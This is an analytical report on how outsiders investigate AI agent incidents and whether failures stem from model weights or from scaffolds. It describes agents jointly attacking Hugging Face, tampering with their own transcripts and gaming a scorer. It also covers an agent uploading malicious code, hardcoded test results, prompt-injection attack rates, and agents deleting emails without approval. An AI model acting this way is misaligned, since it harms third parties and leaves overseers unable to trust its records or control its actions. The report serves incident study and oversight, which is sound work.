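The agents wrote openly about the attack in their reasoning. One noted that it was outside the intended scope, then wrote: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues had an AI label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The AI could give an agent more than one label. It labeled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as wanting solutions or other agents' records, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did.

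OpenAI gives a simpler motive, that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents cared more about tricking the scorer. Both had access to the raw reasoning, but an agent that wants another agent's transcript could have either motive, and Wijk and colleagues say the two were often hard to tell apart. To help distinguish them, researchers could tell an agent that nobody will check how it got the flag and see whether it still joins the attack, but they would need to run the model to do this.

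### How much of the record did they have?

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more when they asked for a broader set. It had chosen these by searching for signs of intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the investigators drew random messages from the board and searched their transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. They found the agent for only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages and traced 25%.

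Most of the attack was therefore missing from the first set of transcripts. OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 more, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the board. In the combined set of about 1,300, they traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the action that posted them and found a likely author for six more. If 5% of the messages had come from agents outside the set, a sample of 100 would include at most one of them less than 4% of the time. The set was therefore close to complete, at least for agents that used this board.

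The fuller set changed the findings. The investigators had thought that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the board, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. It was an agent's name, usually that of a coordinator that handed out hundreds of assignments. Any outside team that receives a selection of transcripts could run the same kind of test if it also gets a second record to sample from.

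Some transcripts stopped early, and others lost their latest part when a sandbox reset to an earlier state. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

### Records that the agents had altered

On the third visit, the investigators also discovered that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts. All the alterations they found were small tests and easy to spot. They looked for subtler ones and found none, but a good enough alteration would be undetectable.

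OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts that outside investigators had. Both could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different log from the one investigators had, but neither report establishes whether they do.

The best protection is a record that the agents can't reach, such as network logs on another machine or the victim's own logs. Hugging Face's investigation helped OpenAI identify its own agents as the intruders. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Hugging Face also reported finding the address of OpenAI's package store during its investigation.

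Access to weights would not repair a damaged transcript. Unless the developer saved the activations during the original run, a researcher has to recompute them by running the transcript through the model again, which isn't possible for any text that is missing.

### Relying on a suspect to read the evidence

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, with about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. OpenAI also raised their rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute and turned off the filters that had blocked some of the work.

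Sol wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow. It missed a large amount of data for an early chart and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and Sol's write-up didn't make clear that the submission was malicious. When the investigators asked another instance of Sol to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the submission.

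Sol was also one of the models that took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. Commenters on the forum LessWrong, where the report appeared as *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, asked whether the investigators could have used Claude or an open-weight model instead. Rereading a sample with a second model would have been a useful check. Hugging Face had already used GLM-5.2 on its own logs of the same attack, so access to the weights of another developer's model could help with this kind of check.

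### Questions that needed the model

The investigators couldn't query the internal model that did most of the damage. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators therefore couldn't run resampling experiments like those Anthropic and AISI ran on Mythos 5. They could report what the agents did and wrote, but couldn't test what would have stopped them.

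The agreed scope did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how the behaviour arose in training. Investigators could have studied the first question with more transcripts, but they would have needed the model to study the second.

To address the question about training, OpenAI searched the reasoning from its past training runs. It found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings when the intended tools didn't work, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent, told to recreate a software library without seeing the original, broke into the place that held the original, copied it and received a reward. In rare cases agents had also learned to leave each other notes in shared systems. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly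 flat, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to share, rose sharply. OpenAI believes this grew out of exercises in which agents did better by collaborating.

That account is plausible, but it relies on OpenAI's interpretation of its own records. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside the scope of their work. A rise in bad behaviour during training also doesn't show which exercises caused it.

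Even with the internal model's weights, outsiders would have found this failure hard to reproduce. The agents attacked alongside hundreds of others, who gave them credentials, tools and encouragement. Researchers could restart one agent from the moment it found the board, but to replay the whole incident they would have to run hundreds of agents together and build copies of the package store and Hugging Face's systems.

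### How AISI discovered its own incident

AISI, an outside researcher, itself caught the incident that Järviniemi and colleagues later investigated, in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. According to AISI's technical report, as quoted by Willison, the 122 runs were attempts at two hacking challenges between July 25 and 28, and ten contained unsanctioned actions. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* adds that the runs involved seven models and that the project's maintainer rejected the code.

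AISI noticed the problem because its general monitoring picked up unusual network traffic. CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* describes the traffic as unusual data transfers from AISI's research systems and reports that the institute contained the incident within about an hour. Detecting the transfers required neither model weights nor reading the agents' reasoning. AISI had this evidence because it ran the tests on its own infrastructure.

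About 8% of the runs contained an unsanctioned action. At that rate, about 35 runs would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one, so outsiders with a modest budget can find failures like this if they log what their agents do. The rate applies only to this test and this mix of models, since Mythos 5 took nearly all of the unsanctioned actions. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, had not explicitly told them what they were forbidden to do online. In a statement quoted in Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, AISI said that its design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour.

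OpenAI also had early warnings. Around May 26, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, a security tool flagged agents that were scanning the company's internal network. Staff traced the scans to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package store as a message board. On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. These people worked for the company that owned the weights and had found an early form of the failure, but they misjudged how serious it was.

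### When can investigators trust the reasoning?

After the incident, OpenAI expanded its automated monitoring of chains of thought. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this claim in hindsight, but it is believable because the agents wrote openly about cheating and deceiving the grader. Wijk and colleagues searched for agents that planned to doctor their reasoning and found none. They suggest that because OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought, its models may have learned to write them without regard to who reads them.

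*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Somebody who monitored only the reasoning would have missed this larger share, and the model would have looked better because it discussed fewer shortcuts.

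An investigator should ask the developer whether any training rewarded or punished what the model wrote in its reasoning. The answer isn't in the transcripts, and nobody knows how to read it from the weights. Google's staff had applied such a penalty by accident, so even an honest answer can be wrong. The written reasoning is also more informative when the task is so long and complicated that the model has to plan in writing. An agent can take a simple shortcut without spelling it out, but it would have a harder time coordinating a break-in with 700 others without writing down its plans.

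An agent's reasoning can still mislead even if nobody has trained it to look good, and it tends to be better evidence of what the agent is about to do than of why. Mythos 5 wrote down its plan to upload a malicious package and then carried it out, but its stated belief that the internet was simulated explained very little of its behaviour. *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs* argues that researchers need a model of how an AI makes decisions, because judging whether an action was misaligned or an honest mistake requires assumptions about the process behind it. A transcript contains the action and the AI's own account of that process, but researchers need experiments to test the account.

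The best argument for examining a model's internals is that they can add more when its text is less informative. Similarly, in the Pando benchmark's formula, the possible gain from a tool grows as the model's own explanation becomes less informative. Tools that read activations could become much more valuable than they are today if developers train models in ways that make their reasoning less candid, or if models come to do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

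However, the formula gives only an upper limit, and the tools don't work any better when an explanation is uninformative. Three of the tools added nothing in the August study of behaviour that nobody had planted. Transcripts also record actions as well as reasoning. Google could count the unmentioned shortcuts, so it must have detected them some other way, presumably from what the model did. OpenAI's agents tampered with parts of the record of their actions but left their reasoning alone. Internals would be hardest to replace if an agent could hide both its reasons and its actions.

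A LessWrong commenter raised a different worry, that agents could coordinate without any single transcript revealing it, even if every agent writes honestly. Staff would see only summaries of thousands of transcripts, written by models that may be biased towards the agents. Reading activations wouldn't solve this, because it would add far more data about each agent without showing how the agents are connected.

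### What METR says investigators need

In late July, before its researchers went to OpenAI, METR listed what a full investigation requires. The table compares that list, as relayed in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, with what Wijk and colleagues got.

| Access METR asks for | What it would help to establish | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
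|---|---|---|
| Running every model involved | Whether the behaviour recurs in similar situations, and what changes it | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts or environments | What happened, and in what order | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from one week |
| Interviews with staff | How the developer built the systems and chose the data | Nine researchers |
| AI-assisted searches of training data | How often similar incidents occurred in training | Nothing, as training was out of scope |
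| Training ablations | Which parts of the training caused the behaviour | Nothing, for the same reason |

In an ablation, researchers remove part of the training data, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour disappears. The Decoder mentions that ablations would help with an even more thorough investigation.

The list doesn't include a copy of the weights or access to activations. Weights would help with the first item, but a service run by the developer would work as well if it allowed edited transcripts and turned off the filters. The finished weights that outsiders get with an open model aren't enough for an ablation, which requires the training data, the training software, a great many chips, and the weights from before the training in question.

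The strongest reason to want weights anyway is that a developer can withdraw access to a model. OpenAI cut off access to the model METR most needed to run, and an outside body with its own copy could have continued investigating. But the model had just broken into other companies' systems, which is a very good reason not to make more copies. It would be safer for the developer to keep such a model available to investigators in a sealed environment. One LessWrong commenter saw no good reason for OpenAI to keep even its own researchers from using the model permanently.

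### Scope, redaction and employee-like access

The same discussion contains sharp criticism of the terms. OpenAI set the period covered, which left out most of the earlier misuse of the package store and the later incident in which agents took control of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigators could address only seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. One commenter argued that nobody should call such a report independent, and asked for access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

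Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and they say this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. The criticism of the report's scope, as recorded, seems right to me, because the questions left out were about causes, which matter most for preventing a repeat. But the investigators did publish their finding about altered transcripts, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account, so the charge that the report lacks all independence goes too far.

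At OpenAI, the investigators couldn't search the company's systems and had to request each set of data, so they had less than half of the relevant transcripts during their first two visits. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access", which could fix part of this problem. The team should be able to look for what it needs and notice things it didn't know to request. METR has yet to publish findings on Anthropic's four incidents, so it is too early to say how much difference the access makes.

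Access to transcripts and staff doesn't guarantee that the public will see the evidence. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which drew on the company's internal data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers can't check METR's account of that evidence, whereas they could test Cohere's findings about Alibaba's model on the same weights.

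## Failures that come from scaffolds, tools and environments

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test with many impossible tasks and a shared package store, and Anthropic's agents reached real companies because of a misconfigured network. Many smaller failures also depend on the scaffold, tools or environment, and researchers can often show this by changing one of these while keeping the model the same.

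### How the same weights can be safe or harmful

As a rough formula,

P(harm) = P(a risky situation arises) × P(the model takes the harmful action in it) × P(nothing stops the action)

The weights mainly affect the middle term, but that term also depends on the text the model reads, which the scaffold assembles. Suppose the server agent comes across a folder it shouldn't delete in 10% of runs, tries to delete it in 20% of those, and gets past the scaffold's checks in half of those attempts. It then does harm in 1% of runs. The rate would fall to zero if the scaffold blocked every such deletion or if the model never attempted one.

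Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessRisk*, ran the same four models in three scaffolds, which many papers call harnesses. Each of their 128 test cases combined an ordinary request with a malicious instruction hidden in something the agent had to read. The attacker's goal came about in the following share of runs:

| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
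| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |

GLM-5.2 was the safest of the four in Nanobot, but attacks on it succeeded more than four times as often in OpenClaw. In one case, it gave away newly changed credentials in OpenClaw but refused the same request in Nanobot. Bai and colleagues suspect that the scaffolds differ in how they show the model where text came from and what the user has authorised, but they caution that comparing transcripts can't prove this. An AI graded the runs, and its judgments of attack success matched software checks 89.7% of the time. Grading errors could therefore explain gaps of a few points, but are much less likely to explain a gap of 42 points.

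### System prompts and tool descriptions

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the scaffold gives the model before any task. In *ClawsBench*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) varied the system prompt separately from the tool documentation. Their agents used imitations of Gmail, Slack, Google Calendar, Docs and Drive. Some tasks tested whether the agents would leak confidential files, delete protected emails or obey instructions planted in a document.

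Agents in OpenClaw that had neither the documentation nor the prompt did harm in at most 4% of safety trials, but they also completed at most 8% of ordinary tasks. They did little harm mostly because they couldn't work out how to use the tools. With both, they completed 39% to 63% of ordinary tasks and did harm in 7% to 23% of safety trials. Where Li and colleagues could separate the effects of the documentation and the prompt, the documentation raised the rate of harm and the prompt, which contained five safety rules, counteracted the increase. In Gemini CLI, Google's own scaffold, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did harm in 48% of trials with the documentation alone and in 33% with both.

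A safety rule can also cause a failure. One rule required agents to reject instructions embedded in documents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read a legal review that prohibited any contract changes until the company had notified its clients. The model classified the prohibition as an embedded instruction, ignored it and changed all five contracts.

A stray line of tool output can change an agent's behavior. The imitation services displayed a warning that authentication was disabled. GPT-5.4 refused 39 runs in OpenClaw because of this warning, but continued despite it in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold.

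Tools can also lead an agent to a wrong conclusion. *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (2026) studied agents that look for the cause of faults in online services. One tool collected evidence for whichever cause the agent suspected. When the agent called it with a wrong suspicion, it kept that suspicion 83% of the time. In 84% to 95% of the runs that ended with a wrong answer, the agent had considered the right one. An agent with permission to repair whatever it blames could easily damage a healthy server this way.

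### Memory and compaction

Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to wait for approval before acting. This had worked on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which summarises older text. The agent began clearing out emails. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," Yue wrote, as quoted by Willison.

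The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* notes that Yue also repeatedly told the agent to stop. The lost instruction can't explain why the agent kept going after that. The model may have ignored the new messages, or the scaffold may not have passed them on while the agent was busy.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) turned a similar inbox task into an experiment. In 100 sessions, no agent deleted emails without approval before compaction, but agents did so in 30 sessions afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had omitted the approval rule. When the user restated the rule just after compaction, the number fell to 13. The rule was in the agents' context during those 13 failures, so the summary can't fully explain them.

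Compaction seems to be dangerous only when the summary leaves out a rule the agent is supposed to follow. *Governance Decay* (2026) reports violations in 38% of the 315 episodes where the summary left out the rule, and none in the 90 episodes where the summary kept it. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents exceeded their limits 87% of the time after a summary that omitted those limits, and never after one that included them.

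The laboratory experiments probably overstate how often compaction causes trouble in practice, because they give the agent a strong temptation to break one particular rule. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined real coding sessions in which users had set rules. Among the rules that came up again after compaction, agents broke 7 of the 24 that the summary had dropped (29%) and 26 of the 137 that it had kept (19%), a difference that could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.6 committed most of its violations before the first compaction, so compaction can't have caused them.

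To diagnose this kind of failure, an investigator has to compare the summary with the text it replaced. Both texts are in a complete transcript, not in the weights.

### Permissions and untrusted content

Replit, a company that sells a coding agent, acknowledged in 2025 that an agent doing development work had deleted data from a live database. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) cites this as an example of how agents differ from chatbots. Whatever led the model to issue the command, it could delete the data only because it had access to the live database.

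The scaffolds that Li and colleagues compared had different permissions. OpenClaw let the agent run only six shell commands unless someone approved an exception. Gemini CLI was "fail-open", which generally means that an action goes ahead when a safety check doesn't work. Flash-Lite, given tool documentation but no safety prompt, did harm in 18% of trials in OpenClaw and 48% in Gemini CLI. After reading both programs' source code, Li and colleagues attributed the gap to the permissions. They didn't run trials that changed only the permissions, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

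They also counted how often agents probed the test's own infrastructure. GPT-5.4 did this 1,471 times in Codex and 25 times in OpenClaw. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did it 377 times in OpenClaw and never in Anthropic's scaffold, Claude Code, so OpenClaw was safer than the developer's own scaffold for only one of the two models.

Tight restrictions can also make an agent look safer than it is. In *Boiling the Frog* (2026), moving GPT-5.3 Codex into the Codex scaffold cut its rate of unsafe changes from 23.1% to 3.8%, but the model also made hardly any of the harmless changes. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of unsafe changes rose slightly in Claude Code, from 20.5% to 24.4%.

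Feng and colleagues pair each of their 212 risky coding tasks with a harmless twin. A risky task counts towards an agent's safety score only if the agent can complete the twin. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code completed 92.0% of the twins and did harm on 20.9% of the risky tasks that counted.

Feng and colleagues also describe a failure that would not appear in a transcript. An agent installs a software package from an untrusted source, and the package's installation script sends the user's credentials to an attacker. The transcript shows an ordinary, successful installation. The evidence of the theft is in the log of the server that received the credentials, so an investigator needs records from the environment as well as from the agent.

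### Task design and scoring

For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks, then used language models to search some of the transcripts for problems. On a web-research benchmark, the task instructions were to return a blank answer if the agent couldn't find the information, but the scaffold's instructions were to return an answer anyway and mark a separate field "false". Some agents explained why they were abstaining. The scorer treated these explanations as wrong answers, so anyone who saw only the scores would have blamed the model rather than the conflicting instructions.

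One scaffold's instructions for a customer-service benchmark included worked examples from the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this leak only after paying for the runs, and had to throw out the results.

Scoring can hide harm as well as produce false failures. Web benchmarks typically give zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks the user's credit card number while attempting the task. Scoring can also reward misconduct. On two science benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. This was dishonest, but it worked only because the tests didn't distinguish real results from made-up ones.

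### Other agents

Several agents working together can fail even when each one acts reasonably. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues had experts read transcripts from seven multi-agent systems and sorted the problems into 14 types. In one breakdown of their results, given in *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), about 42% of the failures came from how people had specified and designed the system, for example with unclear roles or no rule for when to stop. Another 37% came from agents misunderstanding each other or withholding information, and the rest came from poor checking of the result.

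Cemri and colleagues also redesigned a system while keeping the same model. One change raised task success by 9.4% and another by 15.6%. The design clearly caused some failures, but most remained, and the researchers accept that the models' own limits contribute. The failures they studied are mostly unfinished or incorrect work, not the harmful or deceptive actions this report is about.

*MASLab* (2025) examined a system that asks a model to recruit a team of agents and list them in a fixed format. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, 57% of the failures on a mathematics test happened because the model got a format wrong and the software couldn't continue. These failures can't be attributed to the model or the software alone, because a better model would have followed the format and software that tolerated format errors would have continued.

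### Separating causes with a two-by-two experiment

To find out how much the model and the scaffold each contribute, a researcher can test two models in two scaffolds. Suppose a company sells a server agent that runs on a closed model, B, in the company's own scaffold. The researcher has a second scaffold, which keeps the user's rules through every compaction, and a second model, A, with open weights. The failure rates here are invented:

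| Combination | Invented failure rate | Access the researcher needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, researcher's scaffold | 2% | The weights of A, or a service that hosts it |
| Model B, researcher's scaffold | 1% | Ordinary queries to B |
| Model A, company's scaffold | 30% | A copy of the scaffold that accepts other models |
| Model B, company's scaffold | 9% | Ordinary use of the product |

The effects, in percentage points, are

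scaffold effect = average of (30 − 2) and (9 − 1) = 18

model effect = average of (2 − 1) and (30 − 9) = 11

interaction = (30 − 2) − (9 − 1) = 20

The interaction measures how much the scaffold's effect depends on the model. Here the company's scaffold adds 28 points to A's failure rate but only 8 to B's. With 100 runs of each combination, the margin of error on the interaction would be about 11 points either way, so a small study can detect only a large interaction.

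Bai and colleagues report results for GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M3 in two scaffolds, OpenClaw and Nanobot. On average, attacks succeeded about 23 points more often in OpenClaw than in Nanobot. In OpenClaw, they succeeded 23.5 points more often on GLM-5.2 than on MiniMax M3, but in Nanobot they succeeded 14.2 points less often, an interaction of 37.7 points. Because these two differences nearly cancelled out, the average difference between the models was only about 5 points, which understates how much the model mattered.

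Gringras (2026) found the same kind of cancellation in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, a study of six models with 60,112 scored answers. The choice of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes. But on one set of questions about flattery, a scaffold that splits each question among several copies of the model lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The scaffold often dropped the multiple-choice options when it split a question, so the copies answered a different question from the one on the test. The 0.5% figure is also weak evidence about agents, because the tests were questionnaires on topics such as bias and truthfulness and didn't involve actions such as deleting files or sending emails.

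Running the four combinations doesn't require looking inside a model. The hardest one for an outsider to run is usually A in the company's scaffold. *HarnessSafe* (2026) notes that Claude Code works with many different models, and Feng and colleagues swapped models in five scaffolds by routing the scaffolds' requests through their own program. But if the scaffold runs on the company's servers, having B's weights would not help, and the company has to run that combination itself or share the code.

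Downloaded weights do help in one way here, by keeping the model the same throughout the experiment. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the model behind an API endpoint without notice, and a change partway through would look like an effect of the scaffold.

The two-by-two design also treats each scaffold as a single package. To learn whether the prompt, the permissions or the compaction is responsible, the researcher has to change one at a time, as Li and colleagues did with the prompt and the documentation. Few researchers have the resources to test every combination. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analysed 29,923 runs covering 54 models and 13 scaffolds, but so many model-scaffold pairings were missing that it could only partly separate the models' effects from the scaffolds'.

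### Do most agent failures lie outside the weights?

There is no reliable figure for what share of agent failures come from the system around the model, though people who build agents often say that most do. There is also none for how often the model and that system both contribute to a failure.

The dataset in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, by Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), comes closest to answering the question. People read the records of 50 failed runs, found the first error that mattered in each, and labelled it under a scheme that assigns the fault to the model, the scaffold, the environment or the grader. Only two models produced the runs, both in Claude Code, and 50 runs chosen for variety can't show how common each cause is in general. Labelling more runs automatically isn't yet a solution, because the best AI judge scored 0.608 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement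 with the human labels. Raj and colleagues also point out that many models hide their reasoning, so the real first error may not be in the record.

Kapoor and colleagues found that agents ran into an obstacle in the environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. On two of the same three benchmarks, the agent's final answer broke an explicit instruction in more than 60% of failed tasks. A single run can count towards both figures, so they don't show what share of failures came from the environment and what share came from the model. An obstacle also didn't necessarily cause the failure, since many agents recover.

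Other researchers allow a failure to have several causes. For *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), reviewers gave each of the 263 failures in one setting a primary label for the earliest mistake that explained the outcome, and secondary labels for later problems. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses multiple labels because several causes can interact. *Agent System Operations* (2026) warns that several labels may only mean that the annotators weren't sure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore recommends accepting "unresolved" as a verdict. It advises investigators to rule out the grader and the environment before blaming the agent, then rerun the same case with one thing changed.

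Rerunning an agent with a different model doesn't always show whether the original model caused a failure. *ProbeAgent* (2026) grouped 961 failures by specific error, and some errors persisted after a change of model or scaffold. If an error persists after a change of model, the cause may be the scaffold, tools or environment, or both models may have the same weakness.

A more basic problem, which better data would not fix, is that a share of the blame means something only in comparison with a particular alternative, such as a specific other scaffold or model. In the invented example, replacing the company's scaffold would cut model A's failure rate from 30% to 2%, so 93% of the failures are "due to the scaffold". Replacing the model instead would cut the rate from 30% to 9%, so 70% are "due to the model". Both statements are correct, although the percentages add up to 163%.

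In Bai and colleagues' table, the choice of model accounts for about 66% of the variation among the 12 combinations of model and scaffold, the choice of scaffold for about 19%, and their interaction for the remaining 16% or so (calculated from the published rates). On this evidence, the model mattered more than the scaffold, the opposite of what the popular claim suggests. However, a study with four similar models and three very different scaffolds could easily reverse the result.

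### The model still chooses the action

Many alignment researchers would object to so much emphasis on scaffolds, tools and environments. A faulty environment can give a model the opportunity to misbehave, but whether it does so depends on the model. The misconfigured network, for example, did not make Mythos 5 publish a malicious package. Scaffolds will always have bugs, and a developer can't inspect every scaffold its customers build, so a well-aligned model should behave well even when the other safeguards fail.

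There is good evidence that an agent's safety depends partly on its model. *HarnessSafe* kept Claude Code fixed and changed the model. Its measure of attack success was 24.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Feng and colleagues found that models that performed about equally well on harmless tasks could differ markedly in how safely they handled risky ones. In Bai and colleagues' OpenClaw runs, MiniMax M3 pointed out the danger 97.9% of the time, yet the attacks still succeeded in 31.2% of runs. In at least some of those runs, the model had the information it needed and went ahead anyway.

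The compaction experiments support this view only in part. In *Governance Decay*, losing a company's own rules from the summary raised violations by 50 points, while losing rules that matched the model's safety training raised them by only 6. Training therefore protects against some failures of the scaffold. But it can't teach a model the rules particular to one company, such as having the legal team approve every contract, and the model can't follow such a rule if the summary omits it. At best, training can give the model cautious habits, such as asking before it does anything irreversible.

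The objection is right about responsibility, but it doesn't follow that investigators need the weights. The evidence for the model's part in these failures came from swapping models and counting the outcomes, which an outsider can do with ordinary queries. Access to a model's internals becomes relevant later, when a failure persists through every change to the scaffold and disappears only with a different model. The investigator then knows that something about the model matters but still has to find out what.
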